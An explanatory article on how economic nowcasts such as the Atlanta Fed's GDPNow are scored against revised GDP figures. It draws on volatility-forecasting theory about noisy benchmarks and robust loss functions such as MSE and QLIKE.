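# Evaluating nowcasts when the target is never directly observed: building oracle benchmarks from revised data

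## What a nowcast is scored against

A nowcast estimates the present or very recent value of a quantity, called its target, before anyone has officially measured it. Central banks and forecasting firms nowcast gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces), inflation and employment, and epidemiologists nowcast infections. *A Leading Indicator of Economic Activity* (García Carreira, López Fernández and Rodríguez Corrochano, 2026), a working paper from Spain's statistics office, distinguishes nowcasts from forecasts and flash estimates by when they are made. A forecast comes when few or no official data exist on the period being estimated, a nowcast comes during the period or shortly after its end, and a flash estimate usually comes some time after the period has ended.

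GDPNow, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's model, is a well-known example. It splits US GDP into 13 components, estimates each one from newly published data using regressions called bridge equations, and adds up the results, imitating the government's method. On 26 August 2026, five weeks before the third quarter ended, GDPNow's estimate of that quarter's growth was 4.6%, according to the Atlanta Fed text in InsuranceNewsNet's *Latest Third-Quarter GDP Growth Estimate 4.6 Percent* (2026). (US growth figures are annual rates, meaning the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year.) Three months later, Chinn (2026) reported a nowcast of 2.9% for the fourth quarter in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*.

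The 4.6% nowcast can be judged by its difference from the official figure, but that difference depends on which release is used. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, published 3.4% in *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Four weeks later it published 4.3% in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The nowcast was too high by 1.2 percentage points against the October figure and by 0.3 against the November one.

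### Why official figures arrive late and keep changing

Statistical offices have to wait for firms to return survey forms and for tax authorities to process accounts, so the sooner they publish, the more they have to estimate and, probably, the more they revise later. BEA publishes its first estimate of quarterly GDP about a month after the quarter ends, then a second and a third at monthly intervals. Each published estimate for a given period is called a release. According to *Data Revisions and Real-Time Forecasting* (Clements and Galvão, 2019), trend extrapolations, aided by related indicators, stand in for 25% of GDP's components in the first estimate, 23% in the second and 13% in the third. Britain publishes a monthly GDP figure about forty days after the month ends. García Carreira and colleagues report that its first version rests on roughly 80% of the source data that the quarterly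 accounts use, with short-term forecasting models supplying the rest.

Missing source data take years to come in. Every autumn BEA revises its past figures, typically for the last five years, and the September 2026 update was to run from the first quarter of 2021 to the first quarter of 2026 (BEA, 2026). BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) lists tabulations of tax returns for 2023 among the update's sources, so some evidence about 2023 was due to reach the GDP figures almost three years after that year ended. According to the same document, BEA also recalculates its seasonal factors, which remove regular yearly patterns such as December shopping, so the figure for an old quarter can change without new data about that quarter. BEA changes its methods too, and in 2026 it dropped a price index for legal services that had begun to move erratically.

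Agencies also make benchmark revisions at longer intervals, adjusting a whole series to match a fuller count and often changing definitions at the same time. This sense of "benchmark" is unrelated to scoring nowcasts. *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time* (Croushore, 2025) gives the example of July 2013, when BEA widened its definition of output to include intellectual property products, which raised GDP for most past periods. A forecaster in 1971 could not have been trying to predict GDP under the 2013 definition.

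The table shows US growth in four quarters across successive releases, in per cent at annual rates. The last column gives the figures as they stood on 25 November 2026.

| Quarter | First estimate | Second estimate | Third estimate | As of 25 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Q1 2026 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Q2 2026 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Q3 2026 | 3.4 | 4.3 | not yet published | 4.3 |

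BEA published four estimates of GDP growth for the first quarter of 2026 in five months. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) put it at 2.0%. The second estimate, in May 2026, cut this to 1.6% after revising down investment and consumer spending. The third, in June 2026, raised it to 2.1%, chiefly because BEA revised down imports, which are subtracted in calculating GDP. The annual update, published in September 2026 with the third estimate for the second quarter, raised it to 2.5%. The 2025 row comes from FloorDaily's *Q2 GDP Revised Up to 3.8% in Third Estimate* (2025), a trade site's copy of BEA's announcement, and from the chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*.

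Revisions have even changed the sign of one quarter's growth. BEA's third estimate for the first quarter of 2025, reposted by Economic Populist, was a 0.5% fall, which the annual update that September revised to 0.6%. By November 2026, Brown's chart of BEA data showed 0.1% growth for the same quarter. A nowcast of slight growth for that quarter was therefore wrong against the 2025 figures but is right against the 2026 figures.

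A vintage is a whole series as it stood on a given date, and the last column of the table comes from one. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia archives vintages in its Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists, which goes back to 1965 for US real GDP. A single vintage contains figures of different ages. Its older entries are mostly mature figures, meaning estimates that have been through most of their expected revisions, while the newest entry may be a month old. Revisions are common to all statistical offices. Clements and Galvão summarise a study of 18 OECD countries, which found that growth figures moved by an average of 0.18 percentage points, up or down, within five months of publication, and by 0.40 within three years. For most countries, upward and downward revisions roughly cancelled out.

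### News and noise

Economists explain data revisions as news or noise. If a revision is news, the early figure was the best estimate possible at the time, and the revision reflects information that arrived afterwards. If it is noise, the early figure was the truth plus a measurement error, and the revision removes some of that error.

Clements and Galvão show how an agency's own behaviour can produce either one. Suppose its source data equal true growth plus a random error. If the agency publishes the data as they come in, an unusually high first figure is probably high partly by mistake, so a downward revision becomes likely. That is noise, and it is predictable. Suppose instead that the agency shades the reading towards what past growth would lead it to expect, giving the new data a weight of

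σ²ᵥ / (σ²ᵥ + σ²ₑ),

where σ²ᵥ is the variance of genuine surprises in growth and σ²ₑ the variance of the measurement error. With equal variances the weight is one half, so an agency that expected 2% and reads 4% publishes 3%. The revisions that follow are then unpredictable from the published figure, which makes them news.

The usual tests regress the revision (later figure minus first figure) on the first figure and, separately, on the later figure. A nonzero slope in the first regression means that the revision was predictable, so the researcher rejects news, while a nonzero slope in the second counts against noise. Revisions to US GDP look largely like news in the work that Clements and Galvão survey. Other series vary. In one of Clements's own studies of 25 US variables, nine had revisions that looked like news, seven had revisions that looked like noise, and the rest fitted neither label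 cleanly. The answer also depends on which early and late figures the researcher picks. The distinction between news and noise matters for scoring because a noisy first release adds its own error to every nowcast's score, while a first release of the news kind leaves out movements in the economy that nobody could yet see.

### Two ways for a target to be hidden

GDP growth in a given quarter is hidden in the sense that its published value keeps changing. A nowcast can be compared with any of the published values, and the difficulty is choosing which one.

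Other targets have no published value. The US government publishes GDP by quarter, so a nowcast of GDP for the month of May has no official counterpart. The output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could sustainably produce, can only be estimated with a model. Occasionally, the data for a regularly published figure are not collected. The US government shutdown of 2025 kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics from collecting October's consumer prices, so the error of a nowcast of that month's inflation can never be measured. BEA substituted an average of neighbouring months' figures, according to its notes in tedmag's *BEA Releases 4th Quarter and FY 2025 GDP*.

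### The oracle benchmark

Evaluators handle both situations in much the same way. In hindsight, they use later or fuller data to build a series that stands in for the target, and they score nowcasts against it. This series is an oracle benchmark, though few studies use the term. Most refer to "actuals", or to "final" or "finalized" data, and Croushore uses "realized value". Those names suggest more certainty than is warranted, because some gap, the proxy error, always remains between the benchmark and the true target, and the evaluator cannot observe it.

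The simplest of the three usual targets is a release of fixed age, such as each quarter's third estimate or the figure in its first annual update. Every nowcast is then scored against a figure that has been through about the same amount of revision. Researchers disagree about which age to use. Croushore lists six candidates for US national accounts data (the first, second and third estimates, the first annual update, the last figure before a benchmark revision, and the latest figure available) and says there is "no right answer", because revision may never stop. The last figure before a benchmark revision keeps the definitions that forecasters were using. In 1994, for example, they were forecasting a measure of GDP that BEA abandoned in early 1996, when it changed how it weights the components.

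The latest available figure is the easiest of the six to download, and BEA's staff have long treated it as the best one. Fixler and Grimm (2002), in *Reliability of GDP and Related NIPA Estimates*, measured revisions against it on that presumption. But the latest figure for a quarter in 1990 has been through decades of updates and redefinitions, while the figure for a quarter last year has been updated only once or twice. The choice of target can change a study's result. Croushore's correction for bias in professional forecasts of corporate profits as a share of output reduced errors significantly only when the target was the most recent vintage.

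Another benchmark is a later, near-complete count. Some agencies first estimate a quantity from a sample and later obtain records covering almost everyone. For US employment, those records are employers' tax filings. Nowcasts and other early estimates can then be scored against the fuller count.

When no agency publishes the target, evaluators score the nowcast against a model's estimate from the full revised data. One method is temporal disaggregation, which uses related monthly series to split a quarterly or annual figure into monthly values. For example, it can spread a known quarterly total over three months so that the values follow monthly output and sales figures and still add up to the total.

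A more general tool is the Kalman smoother, an algorithm that estimates a hidden series at each date from noisy observations before and after it. The user first specifies how the hidden series tends to move from one date to the next and how reliable each observation is. The algorithm then works forward through time, predicting the hidden series at each date and moving the prediction part of the way towards the new observation, further if the observation is more reliable. Finally, it works backward and revises each estimate using the later data. For example, if April's data don't support a sharp drop estimated for March, the backward run shrinks the drop. Somebody nowcasting in March can run only the forward part, called the Kalman filter, because the backward part needs later data. An evaluator working years later can run both. The smoother's output still depends on the user's assumptions,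 and a nowcast from the same model may score well partly because it shares them.

An oracle benchmark stands in for the outcome itself. In the forecasting literature, "oracle" often refers instead to the best possible prediction by someone who knows exactly how the data arise but cannot see the future. *Beyond Average Error Through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting* (Lin, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial series, for which this ideal prediction can be computed. It splits each forecaster's expected squared error into the variance that even the ideal prediction leaves and the squared distance between the forecast and the ideal prediction. With real economies, nobody knows the ideal prediction. Even a perfectly rational nowcaster would usually miss the oracle benchmark, because outcomes usually differ from the ideal prediction.

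### Revised data as yardstick and as input

Researchers can legitimately score an April nowcast against a figure from September, because the nowcast was meant to estimate what was happening in the economy and the September figure is better evidence of that. But if a researcher reconstructs what a model would have predicted in April 2026 and gives it March's retail sales as revised that autumn, the model has information that no one had in April, and its errors will usually look smaller than anyone could have achieved at the time.

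A real-time test avoids this by using archived vintages to give each nowcast only the data that had been published by its date. Dropping the figures that had not yet appeared is not enough if the remaining ones come from today's database, because they may since have been revised. Even in a properly run real-time test, the model learns its relationships mostly from old, heavily revised figures and then applies them to fresh, unrevised ones. The economists Kishor and Koenig compared this mismatch to building a cider press and feeding it oranges.

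### Measuring the errors

A nowcast's error is the difference between the nowcast and the chosen benchmark. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared errors. Many studies report its square root (RMSE), which is in the same units as the target. The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs. Squaring gives large misses more weight. For example, a nowcaster who misses by 1, 1 and 4 points and another who misses by 2 each time both have a mean absolute error of 2, but their MSEs are 6 and 4.

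A nowcast's MSE is hard to interpret without a comparison, usually with a baseline model, a simple rule such as "the same growth as last quarter" that a useful nowcast should beat. The Diebold-Mariano test checks whether a difference in accuracy is larger than chance would produce. The researcher subtracts one nowcast's squared error from the other's in each period, averages these differences, and divides the average by its standard error, which is adjusted because errors in neighbouring periods tend to be correlated. If the two nowcasts are equally accurate, the ratio should be close to zero, and a value above about 2 or below about -2 is conventional evidence that they are not. Croushore uses a version of the test with a correction for short samples, which matters because thirty years of quarterly data give only 120 comparisons.

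Evaluators use a benchmark to measure how large a nowcast's errors are and to judge which nowcast is better. Revising the benchmark can change the errors without changing the ranking. GDPNow's nowcast for the third quarter of 2026 was 4.6%, so its error fell from 1.2 percentage points against October's release of 3.4% to 0.3 points against November's 4.3%. A hypothetical rival nowcast of 3.6% would have been closer than GDPNow to the October figure but further from the November one. The ranking switches when the benchmark passes 4.1%, halfway between the two nowcasts. If both releases had been below 4.1%, the errors would still have changed, but the rival would have remained closer. Over many quarters, mistakes in a benchmark can inflate every nowcast's MSE yet largely cancel out of the comparison between nowcasts. The conditions for this are best understood for stock price volatility.

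## Stock-market volatility: ranking forecasts against a noisy stand-in

Volatility is how much a price moves. Economists usually measure it by the variance of the daily return, the percentage change in price from one day to the next. Banks need forecasts of this variance to price options and limit their risks, but nobody observes its value on a particular day. A 2% fall in a share price may be ordinary for a turbulent day or exceptional for a calm one, and it is impossible to tell which from that return alone.

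Stock exchanges do not revise past prices the way BEA revises past GDP, but volatility researchers still have to score forecasts against a stand-in for a hidden target. They worked out much of the theory for doing so. They usually make their forecasts the day before, so these are not strictly nowcasts, but the scoring problem is the same.

Researchers write the daily return as r = σz, where σ² is the day's variance and z is a random draw with mean zero and variance one. The squared return, r² = σ²z², equals σ² on average, which is why many studies have used it as the oracle benchmark. On a single day, though, it can be far from σ². If σ² is 1 and z is normally distributed, the squared return is below 0.45 on about half of all days and above 3.84 on one day in twenty.

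### The same forecasts against a sharper benchmark

In the 1990s, studies of shares, bonds and currencies tested the standard volatility models by regressing squared returns on the models' forecasts. The forecasts usually explained less than 10% of the variation in squared returns (an R² below 0.1), which made the models look almost useless. Andersen and Bollerslev (1998), in *Answering the Skeptics*, argued that the benchmark was at fault.

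They used exchange rates rather than share prices, fitting a GARCH(1,1) model to daily changes in the mark-dollar and yen-dollar rates from October 1987 to September 1992. In this model, tomorrow's variance forecast is a constant plus a fraction of today's squared return plus a fraction of the forecast for today. They then forecast the variance of each of the 260 weekdays in the following year. For the mark, the two fractions were 0.068 and 0.898 respectively, so the forecasts moved slowly.

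To build a better benchmark, Andersen and Bollerslev cut each day into 288 five-minute intervals, squared the return over each interval and added up the squares. Economists call this sum realized variance. Each interval supplies a fresh random draw, so the errors largely average out over the day. If the variance is constant within the day and the draws are normal, using m intraday returns instead of one daily return reduces the variance of the error from 2σ⁴ to 2σ⁴/m, where σ² is the day's variance.

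The table shows R² for the same forecasts against four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Mark-dollar | Yen-dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Squared daily return | 0.047 | 0.025 |
| Sum of 3 squared eight-hour returns | 0.133 | 0.095 |
| Sum of 24 squared hourly returns | 0.331 | 0.237 |
| Sum of 288 squared five-minute returns | 0.479 | 0.392 |

The apparent fit rose tenfold for the mark and almost sixteenfold for the yen, although the forecasts had not changed. Without the two most turbulent days of the year, the last yen figure would have been 0.456.

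Even a perfect model would have scored badly against squared daily returns. If the forecast equals σ² every day, R² is the variance of σ² divided by the variance of r². This ratio cannot exceed 1/κ, where κ is the kurtosis of z, a measure of how often extreme draws occur. For normal draws κ is 3, so R² cannot exceed one third. With the parameters Andersen and Bollerslev estimated, a perfect model would have reached an R² of only 0.064 for the mark and 0.096 for the yen.

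They also simulated a million days with known true variance. For the mark, the forecasts had an MSE of 1.221 against squared returns and 0.084 against the true variance, so more than nine tenths of the measured error came from using squared returns as the benchmark. The simulation assumes that exchange rates follow a GARCH-type process, which favours the GARCH forecasts. The real mark data support the simulation, though, with an R² against five-minute returns of 0.479, compared with 0.483 in the simulation. The match was looser for the yen, with 0.392 in the real data and 0.488 in the simulation.

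### When the ranking survives

Andersen and Bollerslev measured how good one set of forecasts was. Choosing between two sets is a different problem, and a poor benchmark may do much less harm there. Let y be the target and b = y + e the benchmark, so that e is the proxy error. The scored MSE of a forecast f is

E[(b − f)²] = E[(y − f)²] + 2E[e(y − f)] + E[e²],

where E denotes an average over many periods. Write this out for two forecasts, f1 and f2, and subtract. The terms E[e²] and 2E[ey] are the same for both and cancel, which leaves

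scored gap = true gap − 2E[e(f1 − f2)],

where each gap is the MSE of f1 minus the MSE of f2.

If e averages zero and is uncorrelated with both forecasts, the last term vanishes. The benchmark then raises both forecasts' measured errors by the same amount and, on average, preserves their ranking, however large its own errors are. The term also vanishes if e is equally correlated with both forecasts. The first condition is easy to defend for volatility, because the error in a squared return is σ²(z² − 1), and a forecaster working the evening before cannot know anything about the next day's z.

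Nowcasters of GDP are in a weaker position, because they often use the same surveys as the statistical agency. A sampling error in a retail survey can then enter both the nowcast and the published figure. Suppose that e has variance 1 and that two nowcasts are

f1 = y + u1, with Var(u1) = 1,

f2 = y + 0.8e + u2, with Var(u2) = 0.5,

where y, e, u1 and u2 are independent and the three errors average zero. The second nowcast has a smaller error of its own but has absorbed most of the benchmark's. Its true MSE is 0.8² + 0.5 = 1.14, against 1.00 for f1, so f1 is better. Scored against b, the error of f1 is e − u1, with an MSE of 2.00. The error of f2 is 0.2e − u2, with an MSE of 0.04 + 0.5 = 0.54. The ranking flips, and f2 appears to be almost four times as accurate. The formula gives the same answer: the true gap is −0.14, E[e(f1 − f2)] is −0.8, and the scored gap is −0.14 + 1.60 = 1.46.

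A weaker link between f2 and the benchmark would not make the scores reliable. If f2 contained 0.7e instead of 0.8e, its true MSE would be 0.99, slightly lower than f1's. The ranking would then be correct, but the scored MSEs would be 0.59 for f2 and 2.00 for f1, which would greatly overstate f2's advantage.

A first release of the news kind causes the opposite problem. Let r be the first release and y = r + v the mature figure, where the revision v is uncorrelated with r and has variance 1. The proxy error of the first release is e = −v. A nowcast that anticipates part of the revision is therefore negatively correlated with e, and the formula moves the scored gap against it. Suppose g1 = r + u1 contains no information about the revision and g2 = r + 0.8v + u2 anticipates most of it, with u1 and u2 as before. Then g2 is far better than g1 against the mature figure but loses against the first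 release, where its 0.8v term counts as error.

| Case | Nowcast | True MSE | Scored MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowcast shares the benchmark's error | f1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| | f2 | 1.14 | 0.54 |
| Nowcast anticipates the revision | g1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| | g2 | 0.54 | 1.14 |

A nowcaster can lose credit in this way only if they know something the agency did not use, such as card payments or tax receipts. If the agency had used everything the nowcasters knew, none of them could anticipate v, and the first release would rank them correctly on average.

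### Which losses keep the ranking

The formula holds for squared errors. Many volatility researchers have preferred other loss functions, because squaring lets a few turbulent days dominate an average. A loss function turns a benchmark b and a forecast h into a penalty. Patton (2011), in *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies*, worked out which loss functions are "robust". A robust loss function ranks any two forecasts in the same order, on average, whether the evaluator uses the true variance or any conditionally unbiased benchmark. A benchmark is conditionally unbiased if its error averages zero given everything known when the forecast was made.

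The 2007 working-paper version contains the proof. Under some regularity conditions, a loss function is robust if and only if it has the form

L(b, h) = G(h) + B(b) + C(h)(b − h),

where C is a strictly decreasing function, G is a function whose derivative is C, and B depends on the benchmark alone. Subtract the loss of one forecast from that of another and B(b) drops out. What remains contains b only once, multiplied by C(h1) − C(h2). The loss gap is a straight line in b, so errors that average zero in the benchmark also average zero in the gap. If the gap were curved in b, they would not.

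MSE has this form, and so does QLIKE, which is log h + b/h. For QLIKE, the gap between two forecasts is log(h1/h2) + b(1/h1 − 1/h2), which is also linear in b. Infinitely many other functions qualify, but Patton proved that MSE is the only robust loss that depends solely on the error b − h, and QLIKE the only one that depends solely on the ratio b/h. *Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies* (2021) mainly uses these two.

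Absolute error is not robust. The forecast that minimises mean absolute error is the median of the benchmark, and the median of a squared return is well below its mean because most squared returns are small and a few are very large. With normal returns, a forecaster who always reports 0.45 times the true variance scores best. With fatter tails (a Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom), the best-scoring multiple is 0.34. For normal returns with a constant true variance of 1, the correct forecast has a mean absolute error of 0.97, while a forecast of 0.45 has one of 0.86. MSE ranks the two correctly, at 2.00 for the correct forecast and 2.30 for the low one.

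Patton examined nine loss functions, and only MSE and QLIKE were robust to noise in the stand-in. With normally distributed returns, the forecast that scored best under the other seven ranged from 0.28 to 3 times the true variance. This largely explains why studies that used several losses kept finding different winners.

A less noisy stand-in for the true variance reduces the distortion. When the stand-in is realized variance computed from the 13 half-hourly returns in a New York trading day, the forecast that minimises absolute error is 0.95 times the true variance. With 78 five-minute returns, it is 0.99 times. These figures assume that variance is constant within the day and prices do not jump, so real distortions may be larger.

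Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, extended the theory beyond variances to targets that can be negative, such as GDP growth. They proved that with a conditionally unbiased benchmark, evaluators can safely compare only forecasts of the mean. They also defined a stricter requirement than a correct ranking, called exact robustness, under which the difference in expected loss between two forecasts must be the same against the benchmark as against the true target. Surprisingly, every loss that preserves the ranking also meets this requirement.

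Absolute error can mislead even when the mean and median are equal. Hoga and Dimitriadis used symmetric distributions to simulate two forecasts with identical average absolute errors against the true target. When they added noise to the target, with half the target's variance, the forecasts' expected losses differed by 0.005. A test of equal accuracy then rejected too often, and the problem worsened as the sample grew from 5,000 to 20,000 periods. A distortion this small would be hard to detect in thirty years of quarterly data. But several studies of inflation and GDP forecasts have used absolute error, and distortions may be larger where errors are skewed.

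### Two robust losses, opposite rankings

Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, object to the common practice of using only robust loss functions, because two of them may rank the same forecasts in opposite ways.

MSE and QLIKE can rank forecasts differently even when the benchmark is the true variance. Suppose the true variance is 1 every day, and compare a constant forecast of 0.4 with a constant forecast of 1.8. Their squared errors are 0.36 and 0.64, so MSE favors the low forecast. QLIKE, shifted so that a perfect forecast scores zero, is b/h − log(b/h) − 1, where b is the benchmark and h is the forecast. It gives 0.58 for the low forecast and 0.14 for the high one, so it favors the high forecast. Adding an unbiased proxy error would leave both gaps unchanged on average, so noise does not cause the disagreement. It arises because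 MSE depends on the difference between forecast and benchmark, whereas QLIKE depends on their ratio and penalizes forecasts that are too low more heavily.

The same thing happened with real share prices. Patton compared two forecasts of the variance of IBM's daily return over 2,500 days from 1994 to 2003. One was the average squared return of the previous 60 days. The other, RiskMetrics, put a weight of 0.94 on its own previous forecast and 0.06 on the latest squared return. The table shows Diebold-Mariano statistics, which are positive when they favour RiskMetrics and negative when they favour the 60-day average.

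| Loss | Squared daily return | 65-minute returns | 15-minute returns | 5-minute returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | −0.59 | −0.80 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| QLIKE | 1.94 | 2.21 | 2.73 | 2.41 |

In this comparison the choice of loss mattered more than the choice of benchmark. The sign of the test statistic is the same for every benchmark but differs between MSE and QLIKE. The disagreement is weak, because none of the MSE statistics is close to significant. An evaluator using MSE would have declared a tie, while one using QLIKE with any of the intraday benchmarks would have chosen RiskMetrics.

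Reschenhofer and colleagues are therefore right about the rankings, but their objection applies only to comparisons between imperfect forecasts. Under every robust loss, the true variance scores better on average than any other forecast. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025) makes the related complaint that QLIKE can wrongly favour forecasts that are too high. QLIKE does favour 1.8 over 0.4 in the example above, but raising a forecast that already equals the true variance would still worsen its average score.

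Reschenhofer and colleagues propose two loss functions, derived from the t and F distributions, that give up exact robustness to noise to be less sensitive to extreme days. For intraday data they also allow squared errors of logarithms. Patton's calculations suggest that this last loss works badly with squared daily returns, where the forecast that minimises it is only 0.28 times the true variance. With 78 five-minute returns, that forecast is 0.98 times the true variance, a bias that many users could accept.

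QLIKE works only with positive numbers, and GDP growth is sometimes negative, so evaluators of GDP nowcasts mostly use MSE and seldom have to reconcile results from two robust losses.

### Noise and statistical power

Even with a robust loss, a noisy benchmark makes real differences in accuracy harder to detect. In each period, the proxy error e adds 2e(f2 − f1) to the gap between the squared errors of forecasts f1 and f2. This term averages zero over many periods, but it makes the gap more variable, so the Diebold-Mariano test needs more data to distinguish a real difference from chance.

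Holzmann and Klar (2023), in *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation*, show how much the choice of proxy can matter. They simulated 1,500 days of returns from a GARCH(1,1) model and produced 1,000 forecasts from each of four models: the correct GARCH model and three ARCH models, which use only recent squared returns. The correct model should win, but with MSE and squared daily returns, the test statistic for GARCH against ARCH(1), the crudest rival, was an insignificant 0.788. With MSE and realized variance it was 3.976, and with QLIKE and realized variance it was 5.589.

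Squared returns also put two of the rivals in the wrong order. ARCH(7), which uses seven days of returns, should beat ARCH(1), but the statistic was −0.193, slightly in favour of ARCH(1). With realized variance, it was 2.474, in favour of ARCH(7). A robust loss guarantees the right order only on average, and 1,000 days were too few for the noise to average out.

Holzmann and Klar found a similar but less consistent pattern in three cryptocurrencies, using 1,261 days of hourly prices from May 2018 to October 2021. Under QLIKE, a benchmark built from 24 squared hourly returns separated the models much more clearly than squared daily returns did. Under MSE, the two benchmarks gave nearly the same results for Bitcoin. The tests separated the models more clearly under QLIKE than under MSE for Bitcoin and Ethereum, but less clearly for Ripple. They know of no theoretical reason why QLIKE should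 usually do better.

Unbiasedness can itself be hard to guarantee. Some intraday benchmarks, including estimates of the correlation between two shares, are biased in any finite sample. Li and Patton (2017), in *Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Accuracy using High Frequency Data*, distinguish the true hypothesis, that two forecasts are equally close to the target, from the proxy hypothesis, that they are equally close to the benchmark. A test against the benchmark is also a valid test of the true hypothesis if

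√P × (expected scored gap − expected true gap)

shrinks to zero as P, the number of forecasts, grows. In other words, the distortion from proxy error must be small beside the ordinary sampling error of the comparison.

If the loss gap has a standard deviation of 1 from day to day, the standard error of its average over 1,000 days is about 0.03. A distortion of 0.001 is then negligible, but one of 0.1 could determine the test's result. Over 100,000 days the standard error falls to 0.003 and even a distortion of 0.001 starts to matter, so a longer sample requires a better benchmark. Li and Patton's condition covers absolute error as well as the robust losses. They applied the method to forecasts of the correlation between share returns and found, across a range of benchmarks, that models using intraday data were more accurate. Allowing correlations to rise more after joint falls in price did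 not improve the forecasts.

Macroeconomists cannot use this method. As Hoga and Dimitriadis point out, it requires the number of intraday observations to grow faster than the number of forecasts, and quarterly GDP has no intraday observations. Evaluators of GDP forecasts therefore have to rely on unbiasedness and on the most accurate figures available.

Hoga and Dimitriadis tried this on US growth from 1985 to the third quarter of 2019. They compared forecasts made one, two and four quarters ahead by the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the Federal Reserve's staff. Forecasts made later should be better, and they tested how clearly each benchmark showed this. In all 12 tests the p-value (the probability of so large a gap if the forecasts were equally good) was lower with the latest vintage than with the first release, but the improvement was modest. At the 10% level, five tests were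 significant with the latest vintage and one with the first release. At the 5% level, none were significant with either.

Hoga and Dimitriadis also tried GDPplus, a series that combines the spending and income measures of GDP with a Kalman smoother and that its makers regard as more accurate than either. It gave the lowest p-value in five of the six tests on the professional forecasters, but the ordinary spending measure gave the lowest in all six tests on the Federal Reserve's forecasts. To check the benchmarks for bias, they tested whether the differences between them were predictable, and rejected unbiasedness at the 5% level in only 2 of 75 tests. They acknowledge that this check would not detect a bias common to all the benchmarks.

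Their argument for later vintages treats a release as true growth plus an independent error, which is the noise account. If revisions are pure news, the first release varies less than the mature figure and, provided no forecaster knew more than the agency, is also unbiased. It would then be the more precise benchmark for ranking forecasts, even though it is further from the truth.

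## US quarterly GDP growth: first, second and later estimates

Between October and November 2026, BEA raised its estimate of third-quarter US GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, mainly because it revised up investment and consumer spending. The last GDPNow nowcast for the quarter, published the day before BEA's first estimate, was 3.3% (Atlanta Fed, 2026). It was 0.1 percentage points below the first estimate and 1.0 below the second.

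The table shows errors for five of GDPNow's nowcasts for the quarter. Each error is the nowcast minus BEA's figure, in percentage points. The 3 September nowcast comes from the Atlanta Fed's web page, *GDPNow* (2026).

| Date of nowcast | GDPNow | Error against first estimate (3.4) | Error against second estimate (4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August | 4.6 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| 3 September | 4.7 | +1.3 | +0.4 |
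| 1 October | 3.7 | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| 20 October | 3.5 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| 28 October | 3.3 | −0.1 | −1.0 |

GDPNow became more accurate as monthly data came in when scored against the first estimate, as its makers say it generally does. Against the second estimate, it became less accurate from September onwards, and its last nowcast was the worst of the five. The August nowcast was probably closer to 4.3% by luck, since it used much less data about the quarter, and one quarter is too little to judge a model on. But whether the August or the October nowcast was more accurate depends entirely on whether the benchmark is above or below 3.95%.

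A narrower measure of growth shows the same pattern. Final sales to private domestic purchasers, which some economists call "core GDP", consist of consumer spending and private fixed investment and leave out trade, government and inventories. Econbrowser's *On the Eve of the 2026Q3 Advance GDP Release* (2026) gives GDPNow's last nowcast of their growth as 4.7%. BEA's first estimate was 4.9% and its second 5.8%, so the error grew from 0.2 to 1.1 points. Leaving out inventories and trade did not keep the error from growing, because BEA largely revised spending and investment.

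BEA's income-side measure of output grew 4.4%, which gives the second estimate some support. BEA plans to publish its third estimate on 23 December 2026, and GDPNow's error will change again if that estimate differs from 4.3%.

### What scoring on the first estimate rewards

The Atlanta Fed scores GDPNow on first estimates because it designed the model to predict them. The model imitates BEA's method, forecasting any monthly source data that are still missing, and Atlanta Fed staff never adjust its results by judgment. The Atlanta Fed cites a 2009 paper in which the economists Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright explained why the Federal Reserve Board's staff forecasts were accurate. By copying BEA's procedure, the Board's staff could form "a relatively precise estimate of what BEA will announce".

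A bond trader who wants to know what number will appear at 8:30 on Thursday morning should score nowcasts against the first estimate. For this purpose it is the target itself, so there is no proxy error. Someone who wants to know how fast the economy is growing is using the first estimate as a proxy, and scoring against it favours nowcasts that imitate BEA's methods. Suppose BEA's first estimate extrapolates a trend of 2% growth for a service industry that is really growing at 4%. A nowcast that reproduces the extrapolation scores perfectly on that component, while one that correctly estimates 4% from card payments is penalised. This is the shared error described in the volatility section, where a nowcast scores better by reproducing the benchmark's mistakes.

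GDPNow generally doesn't try to anticipate how later data will change figures that BEA has already published. The main exception is inventories, because a revision to last quarter's inventories changes this quarter's growth. For example, if firms added $50 billion to their stocks in the second quarter and $80 billion in the third, inventories add $30 billion to third-quarter growth. If BEA then raises the second-quarter figure to $60 billion, the contribution falls to $20 billion, even though the third-quarter figure hasn't changed. The model also uses revised retail sales and housing starts to update its estimates of the spending and construction figures that depend on them.

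From the third quarter of 2011 to the second quarter of 2025, GDPNow's final nowcasts had a mean absolute error of 0.77 percentage points and an RMSE of 1.17 against first estimates. Normally distributed errors with the same mean absolute error would have an RMSE of about 0.97, so a few very large misses must have raised the RMSE. Some of them probably came in 2020, when GDP swung sharply during the pandemic. The Atlanta Fed also reports an RMSE of 1.15 from a test on revised data for 2000 to 2013, but this is hardly comparable with the 1.17 because the test covered a different period and gave the model data that nobody had at the time.

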